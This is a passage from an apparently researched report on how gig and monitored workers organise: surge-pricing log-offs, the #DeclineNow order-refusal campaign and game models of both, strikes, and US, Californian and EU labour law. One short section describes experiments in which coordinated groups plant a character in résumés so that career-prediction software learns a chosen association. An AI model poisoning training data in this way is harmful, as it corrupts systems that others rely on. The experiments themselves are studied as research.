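Members also change forums to suit their views. In January 2022, a Fox News interview with one of r/antiwork's moderators drew heavy criticism. The next day, disgruntled members founded r/WorkReform, which gained over 400,000 subscribers within 24 hours. According to Stillman, it attracted people who just wanted better working conditions. Moves this large can change the average opinion in a forum even if no individual's opinion changes. *Measuring the rise and fall of a subreddit using text analytics* compares posts from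 before and after the interview, but this comparison can't show whether individual members changed their views.

Maffie surveyed 450 ride-hailing drivers for *The Role of Digital Communities in Organizing Gig Workers*. Drivers who interacted more often with other workers online had a better opinion of what unions could achieve and were more interested in joining a drivers' association.

*Partial Exit and Voice in the Labor Market* uses Lyft's growth as an outside change to get closer to cause and effect. It covers 59 US cities where Lyft gained market share from Uber at different times between 2014 and 2018. As Lyft grew in a city, drivers there posted more about signing up for Lyft and about organising. This suggests competition between employers affects what drivers discuss. It doesn't show that the discussion changed anyone's views, because drivers with a second company to work for might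 have become bolder without reading the forum.

Researchers could survey new workers before and after some of them joined a group to see whether future members already differed from the rest. But a driver might join because of a pay cut that would have changed the driver's views anyway. Researchers could avoid this problem by inviting a random selection of new workers to a group.

Suppose researchers invite 500 of 1,000 new drivers to join a drivers' group. 200 of them join, and 50 of the other 500 find the group on their own. Six months later, 180 of the invited drivers blame the company for low earnings, compared with 150 of the others. The invitations therefore produced 150 extra members and 30 extra people who blame the company, so joining changed the minds of about one in five of the extra members. The calculation includes invited drivers who stayed away, because drivers who choose to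 join may already differ from those who don't. It also assumes that the invitation had no effect except through the group, and that members did not influence drivers outside it.

Even this trial would be rather small. The difference between 36% and 30% would have a standard error of about three percentage points, making it barely distinguishable from chance. With 4,000 drivers, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points.

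No study of platform workers appears to have used random invitations to test whether peer groups change how people see their labour. Researchers have surveyed crowdworkers about surveillance and commitment to a platform, but not to measure the effect of joining a group. A trial would have to distinguish between kinds of group. If a forum for earnings tips made drivers keener to treat the work as a game and a forum about pay rules made them more critical, a trial that combined the two could find no average effect even though both had changed drivers' views.

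## When workers refuse jobs together

Workers can refuse jobs together without agreeing on who is to blame for low pay or whether they are really their own bosses. Each only has to believe that refusing will raise pay and that enough others will refuse too. In one US case, ride-hailing drivers switched off their apps at the same moment so that the software would register a shortage of cars. In another, food-delivery drivers declined low offers one after another so that the software would raise them.

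### Switching off at an airport

In 2019, 120 to 150 drivers at a time waited for evening passengers in a car park outside Reagan National Airport, near Washington. Several times a night they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, according to a local television report, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*. The software detected no available drivers and raised the surge fee, the extra charge that apps add when passengers outnumber cars. The drivers then switched back on and took passengers at the higher fare. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes one driver who told the station, "Everyone will get the surge." This driver put the increase at $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Drivers said they did it because their pay no longer covered their expenses.

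Salon (2019) reported that drivers elsewhere in the country soon described doing the same. The idea was older than the Reagan case. Sophos News (2017) quotes a forum exchange from a study of Uber drivers in New York and London. One driver urged the others to stay logged off until fares rose, and another warned that Uber would find out. After the airport story, Lyft threatened to deactivate drivers who tampered with fares, and Uber called the behaviour "neither widespread or permissible".

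### A game for two drivers

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, use a game with two drivers to explain when switching off pays. The fare depends on D, the average number of customers, and S, the number of drivers with their apps on. If there are at least as many drivers as customers, customers pay the base fare. Otherwise,

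fare = base fare + maximum surge × (D − S) ÷ D.

Drivers who have switched off can switch back on and accept a customer before the software lowers the fare. For simplicity, drivers are assumed to keep the whole fare.

Suppose the base fare is $10, the maximum surge is $10 and there are 1.5 customers on average. If both drivers stay on, the fare is $10 and each has a 75% chance of a customer, so each earns $7.50 on average. If both switch off, the fare rises to $20 and the chance stays the same, so each averages $15. If only one switches off, the fare is $13.33. The driver who stays on always gets a customer and earns the full fare, while the other gets a customer only half the time and averages $6.67.

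The first two outcomes are both stable. A driver who switches off alone when both are on drops from $7.50 to $6.67, and one who switches on early when both are off gets $13.33 instead of $15. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The result depends on trust, because switching off earns a driver more on average only if there is more than a one in three chance that the other will do the same. Drivers who share a car park can talk and watch each other, which may be why the best-known case comes from an airport.

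Other conditions change the game:

| Average customers | Maximum surge | Each earns if both stay on | Each earns if both switch off | If one switches off: driver who stays on | If one switches off: driver who switches off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $10 | $7.50 | $15.00 | $13.33 | $6.67 |
| 1.2 | $5 | $6.00 | $9.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 |
| 1.8 | $10 | $9.00 | $18.00 | $14.44 | $11.56 |

With 1.2 customers and a $5 maximum, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if both switched off, but each earns more by staying on whatever the other does, so trusting the other to switch off is not enough to make a driver switch off too. With 1.8 customers and a $10 maximum, each driver earns more by switching off even if the other stays on, so they hardly need to coordinate.

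Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers, who went offline only if enough other idle drivers were willing to do the same, much as in Granovetter's threshold models. The simulated fares showed the same short, repeated surges as the real fares at Reagan.

### When many drivers come back at once

The two-driver game may make the tactic look better than it is, because both drivers get a chance at the top fare. When a hundred drivers return together, the software detects a surplus of cars and starts to lower the fare. In *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022) modelled a market in which the company changes fares gradually and drivers switch off below one fare and return above another. They proved that the resulting fare cycle can be stable, since no driver gains by acting differently alone. In a dense enough market, however, the cycle leaves drivers as a whole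 worse off than a steady fare would.

One of their examples shows why. No passenger will pay more than 1 for a trip on top of a basic payment that covers the driver's costs, and the best steady fare is 0.80. Drivers switch off when the fare falls to 0.30 and return when it reaches 0.90. The fare takes as long to climb as to fall, so passengers can't get a car half the time. After the drivers return, about two-thirds of trips are at fares below 0.60, because more people want a ride when it is cheap. The average fare is about 0.53, a third less than the steady fare, and drivers also spend time waiting.

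Whether the drivers at Reagan gained depends on how many of them got a passenger before the fare fell. A full plane brings many passengers at once, which would help. The drivers kept using the tactic, so they presumably thought it worked, but none of these studies measured their earnings.

Pricing has also become less uniform since then. Both models assume a single fare that everyone can see, but Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft now charge customers very different prices for the same trip. Where Uber sets drivers' pay separately from fares, as in the UK, a shortage could raise fares by more than drivers' pay.

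### Signs of log-offs in price data

To see whether drivers elsewhere did the same, Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million of Uber's price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019, covering 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. They had three to seven days of records for each. They couldn't see which drivers were online, so they looked for routes with the same price pattern as Reagan, where the surge fee jumped repeatedly for short periods on late evenings, with no apparent link to the number of passengers landing.

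The researchers separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from fast ones, which follow the surge fee. Six other locations had surges about as strong and frequent as those at Reagan National Airport: two in New York and one each in Chicago, Montreal, Warsaw and Chennai. Routes in Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surge activity.

The researchers caution that the similarity doesn't prove drivers caused every surge at these places. A concert or a late train could also suddenly raise demand, and the researchers had no measure of demand outside the airports to compare with prices. Uber could check whether drivers caused a surge, because it knows when they log off.

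### What companies can do about log-offs

After the news reports about Reagan, Uber capped the surge fee there. The evening surges continued, but in the price data they all peak at the capped fee.

A cap can make switching off more attractive if high fares drive customers away. Suppose there are 1.8 customers on average, and every $10 on top of the $10 base fare puts off 15% of them. With a maximum surge of $60, a joint log-off leaves 0.18 customers paying $70, or $6.30 per driver, which is less than the $9 each driver would earn by staying on. With a $10 cap, it leaves 1.53 customers paying $20, or $15.30 per driver. Real drivers can switch back on before the fare climbs too high, so they may not need a cap to avoid this loss. But the example supports Schröder and colleagues' view that limiting the surge is not an effective response.

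Yu and colleagues suggest the opposite, a minimum fare, so that drivers have less reason to wait for a better one. Tripathy, Bai and Heese (2023), in *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, consider a freeze period that temporarily stops drivers who have switched off from switching on again. This costs the company nothing directly, but it would lock out a driver who had only stopped to buy a coffee. The company may not want to intervene, because it can profit from the higher fares if customers keep requesting rides. In a related model, Bai, Heese and Tripathy (2023), in *Hiding in plain sight*, find that a bonus can remove the temptation if drivers' total earnings rise whenever more of them are available.

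### Declining low-paid orders

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered food for DoorDash in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, noticed that when one driver declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started #DeclineNow, a Facebook group that urged drivers to refuse any order paying less than $7. It had about 40,000 members by April 2021, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021). Levy declined about 99% of offers.

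The members could act at different times, unlike drivers at an airport. But a driver who declines an order raises its pay only for the next driver offered it, so each member depends on the others to decline orders too.

Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes the best-known evidence that drivers earn more by declining some orders, a test by drivers in a Facebook group. Drivers who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who declined selectively made $21.15. The test covered only about nine hours of work for each approach. It also can't show that the campaign raised pay, because a driver who picks the best orders would earn more even if the app never raised an offer.

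A viral claim that Uber Eats couriers in France push offers to €15 or more by rejecting orders remains unverified, according to Tech Times UK's *Migrant Delivery Workers in France Use Multiple Phones to Push Uber Eats* (2026). James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, wrote that another platform, Deliveroo, raised its offer for a single delivery from £6.04 to £9.20 while he refused it for 90 minutes.

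DoorDash responded that drivers are free to reject orders but that coordinated declining slows deliveries. It rewarded drivers who accepted at least 70% of offers. It also hid part of any large tip until the driver had accepted the order, so drivers couldn't be as selective. The company told NPR that many drivers would otherwise decline repeatedly, in a story carried by KQED as *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike*.

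### How an oversupply of drivers weakens the campaign

Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modelled the campaign in *Decline Now* to see who gains from it. In the model, an order arrives every minute and takes a driver 30 minutes, so 30 drivers can be busy at once. The platform offers each order to a random idle driver, starting at $4. Each refusal raises the offer by $0.25, and the platform again picks an idle driver at random, possibly the one who just refused. Members of the campaign refuse anything below $7, while other drivers accept any offer. Each delivery costs the driver $3.60 in fuel and maintenance.

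An order needs 12 refusals to rise from $4 to $7, and then a member has to receive it again. The platform must therefore pick a member 13 times in a row. If q is the share of idle drivers who are members, the probability is

q¹³.

About a quarter of orders reach $7 when members make up 90% of idle drivers, but only one in 8,192 does when they make up half.

Sigg and colleagues ask how much the campaign raises average earnings, how much non-members gain from it, and whether members earn more than non-members. In the model, a campaign of any size raises average earnings. The other two answers depend on how many drivers compete for orders. The table shows drivers' hourly earnings after expenses in four cases, calculated using the model's rules. The figures for 60 and 150 drivers are approximate.

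| Drivers | Share in the campaign | Members earn | Others earn | Everyone earns without a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Any | $6.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 60 | 90% | $3.10 | $3.20 | $0.40 |
| 60 | 50% | $1.00 | $2.40 | $0.40 |
| 150 | 50% | Less than $0.01 | $0.65 | $0.16 |

With 30 drivers, no other driver is free when an order arrives. A member can refuse the same order 12 times and then take it at $7, so a driver earns more by joining even if no one else joins. This result assumes that the platform keeps raising its offer to a driver who keeps refusing.

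With 60 drivers, non-members can take an order after members have pushed up its price but before it reaches $7. They get less per order than members but many more orders. If half the drivers join, everyone earns more than before, but members earn less than half as much as non-members. With 150 drivers, the 75 non-members can deliver nearly every order, and members are worse off than they would be without the campaign.

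This gives drivers a reason to let others do the refusing, which may explain why #DeclineNow's moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 minimum. "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work," said Josie Lindström, a former moderator who claims to have suspended hundreds. She later left because of what she called a toxic atmosphere. Veena Dubal, a law professor, told Bloomberg News that shaming may have contributed to any success the campaign had, since people seldom stick to such a plan unless breaking it has consequences.

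New drivers are harder to discipline, because they may never have heard of the campaign. Dubal said DoorDash could attract them with bonuses. In McCarty Carino (2021), *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?*, Lindsey Cameron says that refusal can work in a small area such as the Lehigh Valley, but that new drivers or a change to the app could end it. Small areas also helped in the model, where members did slightly better when the platform considered only the ten drivers nearest to each order.

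### Organising in shifts

If too many drivers work at once, Sigg and colleagues suggest dividing the campaign into shifts so that members take turns, each working the same number of hours as before. In the market with 60 drivers, 54 are members. If half the members work at a time, 27 members and six others share the work of 30 drivers, and each member earns about $6 an hour instead of about $3.

Splitting members into shifts might hurt a small campaign, because each shift would have too few members to push up offers. The plan also depends on orders arriving at the same rate all day. If most customers order dinner, members on the afternoon shift would give up the best hours to those on the evening shift. Drivers with a daytime job may be free only in the evening. Shifts also take more organising than declining offers, which each driver can do alone.

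### Collective action against algorithms

#DeclineNow belongs to a wider group of campaigns that researchers call algorithmic collective action, in which people use features of an algorithm to change what it does. Sigg and colleagues list 30 cases, including fans who replay a song to raise its ranking. The idea builds on older social science. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) traces it partly to Marwell and Oliver's theory of critical mass, which holds that collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to get going. In the delivery model, that minimum rises with the number of competing drivers.

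A group's influence also depends on the kind of algorithm. A system that learns from users' data can pick up a pattern that a very small group has planted in that data. Sigg and colleagues model DoorDash's software as following a fixed rule, so a group has less influence over it.

Most theory assumes that members of a group carry out its plan perfectly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when they don't, using software that predicts suitable careers from résumés. Group members placed a particular character throughout their résumés so that the software would learn to link it to a chosen job. When many members made mistakes, the success rate of a group that made up 0.5% of the population fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group half that size was more successful with 10% of its members making mistakes than the larger group was with 40%.

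Lapses by members could do even more damage to a campaign like #DeclineNow, because a single acceptance stops the pay offered for an order from rising. Suppose members make up 90% of idle drivers, but each accepts a low offer one time in ten, perhaps because the rent is due. The share of orders that reach $7 and go to a member then falls from about 25% to about 7%.

Separate groups can also hinder each other. In similar experiments, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* that one group's success could drop from nearly 100% to about 25% when a second group acted at the same time. In one case, the groups had different goals and used different characters, but the software treated the characters as identical. Other pairs of groups helped each other.

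These experiments did not involve gig work, but a similar conflict could arise among drivers. If one group refuses orders below $7 and another refuses orders below $6, the second group helps push offers up to $6 and then accepts them. Few orders would then reach $7, even if every driver followed their group's rule.

### Costs to customers and other drivers

In the first version of the two-driver game, the drivers' whole gain from a joint log-off comes from passengers, whose total payment rises from $15 to $30. Yu and colleagues find that passengers who get a ride may pay less on average over a full cycle, because many travel after the fare has dropped. But nobody can get a car while the drivers are offline. Open protests also delay passengers. In August 2026, passengers at Mumbai's airport waited longer when some drivers stopped accepting bookings, according to Free Press Journal's *App-Based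 Cab Drivers Observe Strike At Mumbai CSMIA Airport*.

Each refusal delays a food order. If each takes 20 seconds, the 12 refusals that raise an offer from $4 to $7 add four minutes. The model of #DeclineNow doesn't include customers who give up because of delays or higher prices, so it probably overstates what drivers can gain.

Drivers who don't join can gain from the campaign, but they may face ridicule and the company's countermeasures. A common minimum can also be a poor fit for some members. Amy Lee, a DoorDash driver near Dallas who runs a website about gig work, objected that costs and the number of orders vary by location. Where few orders pay $7, a driver who follows the rule may spend most of the evening waiting.

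### A possible problem with competition law

*FareShare* (2025), a paper on a tool for contesting account closures, notes that US law typically treats gig workers as independent contractors. That status helped #DeclineNow, because contractors did not have to accept orders. It could also expose them to legal risk, because competition law generally restricts agreements on prices between independent businesses. A court or regulator might see a shared $7 minimum or a planned log-off as such an agreement, which could depend on the country, the workers' legal status and what they agreed.

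A driver who declines low offers alone has made no agreement with others, but a group that sets a minimum offer and suspends members who question it looks more like an organised agreement. The discipline that makes a campaign effective may therefore also make it easier to challenge. Drivers may be safer where the law lets them bargain as a group. Solis (2026) reports in *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks* that unionised drivers in Massachusetts were negotiating a contract with the two companies in November 2026.

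## From informal groups to protests, unions and legal rights

A union is bargaining for the drivers in Massachusetts, whereas #DeclineNow was a Facebook group whose members had a minimum price. Most peer networks are more like #DeclineNow, and their members may share advice for years without electing a representative, calling a strike or going to court. Some groups do take such steps, and the risk to their members depends partly on the law.

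### Ten years of protest on a drivers' forum

Wurm, Matthiesen and colleagues (2025), in *From Connective to Collective Action*, studied how Uber drivers organise protests, using more than 380,000 posts drivers wrote over ten years on the forum UberPeople.net. The title uses two terms from research on social movements. In connective action, people join a protest individually after seeing what others have shared online, without an organisation recruiting them. In collective action, an organisation coordinates people who see themselves as a group.

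The researchers found that drivers' protests moved from connective towards collective action. The protests also went more on the offensive, became more global and attracted more media coverage.

A driver might post a screenshot of a poor fare and suggest staying at home on Friday, and 300 others might do so, each for their own reasons. If the company wanted to end the dispute, it would have nobody to negotiate with, and nobody could tell the 300 when to stop. A drivers' association, by contrast, could choose the date, state one demand, talk to reporters and accept or reject an offer.

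Ten years of posts are better evidence of change than posts from a single point in time, but other things also changed over that decade. Uber grew, which would have brought its drivers more media attention however they organised. Coverage may also have helped organisers find each other. And how drivers talked about protests on a forum may not reflect how many took part.

### Two strikes discussed on Reddit

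Yao and colleagues looked more closely at what individual workers said about two US strikes. In May 2019, Uber drivers struck over pay and job security shortly before the company went public. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, shoppers for the grocery delivery company Instacart struck for more sick pay, protective equipment and a higher default tip. The researchers found 17 posts about the strikes that each had more than 30 comments on Reddit forums for Uber drivers and Instacart shoppers, and analysed the ten most upvoted comments on each post.

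Of these 170 comments, 16 came from people who said they were striking or would strike, and 41 from people who said they would not. Among those who gave an opinion without saying what they would do, 30 supported the strike and 71 opposed it. Declared strikers were about equally rare in the two cases, writing nine of the 100 comments about Instacart and seven of the 70 about Uber.

None of the 17 posts included questions or comments about how to organise the strike. Supporters mostly explained their own decisions. One driver calculated from past trips that Uber took about half of what passengers paid, and refused to drive until drivers received at least 75%. The driver presented this evidence and demand as an individual, much as people do in connective action.

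The sample can't show that the strikes had no organisers. Anyone who feared that the company was reading Reddit would have made plans in a private chat, and posts with many comments tend to be the ones people argue about. But a driver who checked the forum to see whether others would strike would probably have been discouraged.

### Waiting to see who else will strike

Most opponents doubted that a strike would work, often because they expected too few people to join. One delivery worker said a strike would make no difference unless at least 50% or 60% took part.

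Workers had no good way to find out how many others would strike. Some Instacart shoppers judged turnout by how quickly orders disappeared from the app, and one reported being too slow to get a $78 order. This is a poor measure because a valuable order can disappear within seconds even if most shoppers are on strike. It also tends to underestimate turnout, since strikers who have switched off the app leave no visible sign.

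Workers may be willing to strike only if enough others join, but not know how many would. A union can solve this problem by holding a vote. Suppose 80 of 100 workers would strike if at least 60 took part. Without that information, each may wait for the rest, and nobody strikes. If they can sign a pledge that takes effect only at 60 signatures, all 80 can sign without risking a strike with too few people, and 80 people strike, though none of them has become angrier or braver. Yao and colleagues suggest designing software that makes workers' actions more visible to each other, although a list of likely strikers would also be useful to the company.

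Even a well-organised strike may fail if the company can replace the strikers. Commenters expected Instacart to replace strikers easily in March 2020, when many people had just lost their jobs. One shopper who had started the previous week wrote that she had made $1,000 in 37 hours, about $27 an hour, and would gladly take the orders strikers left. A strike can raise the earnings of those who keep working, much as #DeclineNow could benefit drivers who didn't join.

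Others objected to the idea of a strike. One Uber driver wrote that there was no picket line to cross, because independent contractors choose when to work. Thirteen of the 20 workers interviewed also had other work, and one said that he might take a strike seriously at his regular job but not at DoorDash. Only five of the interviewees knew of a campaign they could have joined, and one had taken part in a strike.

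These findings can be consistent with Maffie's survey, in which drivers who had more contact online were more interested in joining a drivers' association. Drivers can express interest in an association without losing a day's pay, as they would by striking. A group could lead most of its members to favour a union and still leave each of them expecting the others to work through a strike.

### Whether platform work prevents protest

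*You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, an Australian study of Uber drivers, examines why there is so little collective dissent in the gig economy. It cites familiar reasons, including isolation, high turnover and drivers who regard the work as temporary, but its main explanation is the software. Drivers see a low fare or a penalty as a fact to work around, because no identifiable person seems to have decided on it. They direct their anger at other drivers or customers, and their individual acts of defiance end up helping the platform.

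By contrast, interviews with 60 delivery workers and ride-hailing drivers in India between 2018 and 2021 suggest that app-based work can bring workers together. The apps sent people to wait in the same places, where they could talk, and company uniforms helped them recognise each other. With no supervisor to ask, they took everyday questions to WhatsApp groups. They also became collectively hostile towards the platform, a single company to which they could address demands about pay.

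The two accounts differ partly because they compare platform work with different kinds of work. The Australian researchers compare it with factory work, where workers meet every day and unions know where to find them. For the Indian workers, the alternative was usually informal work, in which layers of middlemen can hide who the employer is. Platform work could be harder to organise than a factory but easier to organise than a chain of subcontractors. India's drivers and couriers also had shared waiting places, which a driver who takes trips from a suburban home may not have.

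*Delivering Solidarity* (Lei, 2021) compared Chinese food couriers who worked set schedules under local managers with couriers who signed on through an app when they chose. The app-based couriers were more scattered but more likely to protest. Lei argues that the arrangements around the software matter as much as the software. The local organisation above the scheduled couriers contained some of their grievances, while the app-based couriers' contracts and pay added to theirs. If Lei is right, replacing managers with software can remove the people who used to calm disputes.

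Software can also deter strikes by treating them as ordinary absences. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised couriers by reducing their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Couriers could therefore lose future work for striking without any manager deciding to punish them.

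### When monitored employees organise

Employees such as Lannie Duong, the pharmacist whose clinic timed her appointments, have some advantages over drivers. They know who their colleagues are, share one employer and can usually seek a union through an established legal process. Duong also had a complaint other pharmacists could understand. The Associated Press reports that she often needed an interpreter to talk to patients, which takes time, yet she was asked in her evaluations why she spent so long with each one.

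Even so, few of her colleagues spoke up with her. An employee who objects does so under their own name, to the person who sets their hours. The technology workers who backed a union on Slack were just as exposed, but there were many of them.

Fear of retaliation can persist even when nobody knows whether it has happened. Arianna Anaya, a college writing teacher in the same story, discovered that an administrator was reading her comments on students' essays. A colleague criticised her tone, and a few months later the college did not renew her contract, though she doesn't know exactly why. Her colleagues could reasonably have come to fear retaliation even if the decision had nothing to do with her comments.

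Organising can begin without conflict. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that many employers are open about their monitoring and ask employee boards to review it. These boards give workers a place to compare experiences and someone who has to answer them, though they may have no power to remove a tool.

### US law on workers who act together

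The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. This "concerted activity" can include discussing a tracker in a chat group, signing a petition or raising a complaint on behalf of colleagues. A purely personal complaint generally does not count, so the same objection may have more protection after a worker has discussed it with others.

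The act does not cover independent contractors, which is how US platforms usually classify drivers and couriers. It also excludes supervisors, farm workers, domestic workers in private homes and government employees, although other laws protect some of these groups. A manager who sympathises with monitored staff, as some readers of r/antiwork did, may therefore have less protection than the staff. States can protect some of the excluded workers, as Massachusetts has done for its unionised drivers.

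Much of the resistance that spreads through peer networks is also unprotected, even for employees. The act protects strikes, in which employees stop working and give up their pay, but generally not slowdowns, in which they stay at work and deliberately do less. It also does not protect employees who deceive a tracker. Employees have more legal protection when they resist openly, although covert resistance may feel safer.

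The act also has no specific provisions on bossware. According to the Associated Press, New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine are among the states that require employers to tell workers about monitoring, and Maine also restricts the use of cameras in employees' homes and personal vehicles. Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, therefore slightly overstates the gap when she says there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management (interviewed in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant, 2026). But workers who are told about monitoring may still have no right to object.

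### California's 2026 laws

On 30 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on artificial intelligence at work. The most relevant to algorithmic management is Senate Bill 947, which bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the decision against other relevant information (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Two other laws restrict surveillance that infers workers' emotions and ban most surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

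Unions sponsored SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers who rely mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone will have to notify that employee in writing, who can ask which of their data the system mainly used. Employers may not punish people for using these rights, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

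Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show:

| Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|
| Covered "workers" | Covers "employees" |
| Applied to discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Applies to discipline and dismissal |
| Gave workers a copy of the last 12 months of the data used | Gives employees a description of the data used |
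| Let workers sue for damages | Leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

The first two changes probably exclude most app drivers and couriers, whom California treats as contractors. The change from a copy to a description makes it harder for workers to compare their records. Forty employees with a year of records each could check whether the software penalises people who take sick leave. If they only had descriptions saying that the system used "attendance and scan rate", they would know what to ask about but would have no data to analyse.

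The law may also change little for many monitored employees because a human manager already makes the final decision. Duong's managers used call and appointment times in her evaluations, but the law's extra duties would apply only if they relied mainly on an automated system. The coalition behind *Bossware Comes to California* wants workers to have the right to know how their employer uses such tools, to correct their data and to appeal decisions. Lansing reports that the coalition doesn't expect federal rules soon and is working on local ones in four regions of the state.

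### The EU's Platform Work Directive

EU law now takes almost the reverse approach. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through platforms, and many of its rules also apply to the self-employed. It generally does not apply to a warehouse or office that monitors its own staff.

Several of its provisions would help with things that peer groups already try to do for themselves:

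| What workers want to do | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Work out how the software decides | The platform must disclose the main factors and their relative importance, and announce changes that affect working conditions in advance |
| Pool their records | The platform must send a worker's data directly to a third party if the worker asks |
| Talk privately | The platform must provide a private channel and may not access or monitor it |
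| Contest the closure of an account | A human must make the decision and the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect |
| Influence changes to the system | The platform must inform and consult employees' representatives, and pay for their expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country |

The rule about account closures addresses a common fear. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. Having a person make the decision may prevent some of these mistakes, unless that person merely approves what the software recommends.

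The directive also makes it easier for platform workers to gain employee status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that person to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employee status could bring rights such as the minimum wage. It could also reduce the legal risk of coordinated refusal, because competition law generally treats employees who bargain over pay differently from independent businesses that agree on prices.

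Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process private conversations, infer union membership or predict who will take collective action. A manager can still read a public forum, since the posts are not private and reading them requires no automated system. If a worker establishes facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, the platform must prove that it had another reason. This would considerably help a worker in Anaya's position, who suspects retaliation but can't see how the decision was made. But this protection against dismissal covers rights in the directive, and the right to strike comes from other laws.

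### A private channel from the company

The rule on private channels is the most directly relevant to peer networks. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive* explains that, according to the directive's preamble, platform workers need these channels because they lack a common workplace where they can get to know each other and defend their interests. Existing groups reach only a minority of workers, and newcomers often find them by chance. A channel inside the app could reach everyone, including couriers who have never met a colleague.

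However, the directive sets no standard for how well the channel must work. A platform could comply on paper with one that is slow and hard to find. It also has to deal with fraud, abuse and illegal posts without reading the messages itself. Wolters Kluwer's article, which draws on workshops with experts, describes four possible operators:

- a separate team inside the company
- an outside firm
- a trade union
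- a non-profit organisation funded by unions and platforms.

An internal team might not satisfy the ban on access, and drivers who already suspect companies of reading their forums would have little reason to trust it. Several platform operators told the researchers that they were open to union-run channels, which would probably seem safer to workers who like unions but less welcoming to those who don't. Even a channel that nobody trusts with secrets could be useful, because couriers could meet there and then move to a chat of their own.

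### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli).

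The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so couriers in the other 23 countries generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law includes its rules. Stawiska also reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, although the directive bars them from using it to justify reducing the protection platform workers already have.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting a whistleblower directive late.

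Workers in those countries can still use older laws. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, Simet and Bacciarelli report. The Bologna couriers also won their case six years before the directive's deadline. But a union or another organisation usually has to pay for a lawsuit and gather the evidence, so the workers who most need a private channel to find each other may be the least able to go to court.
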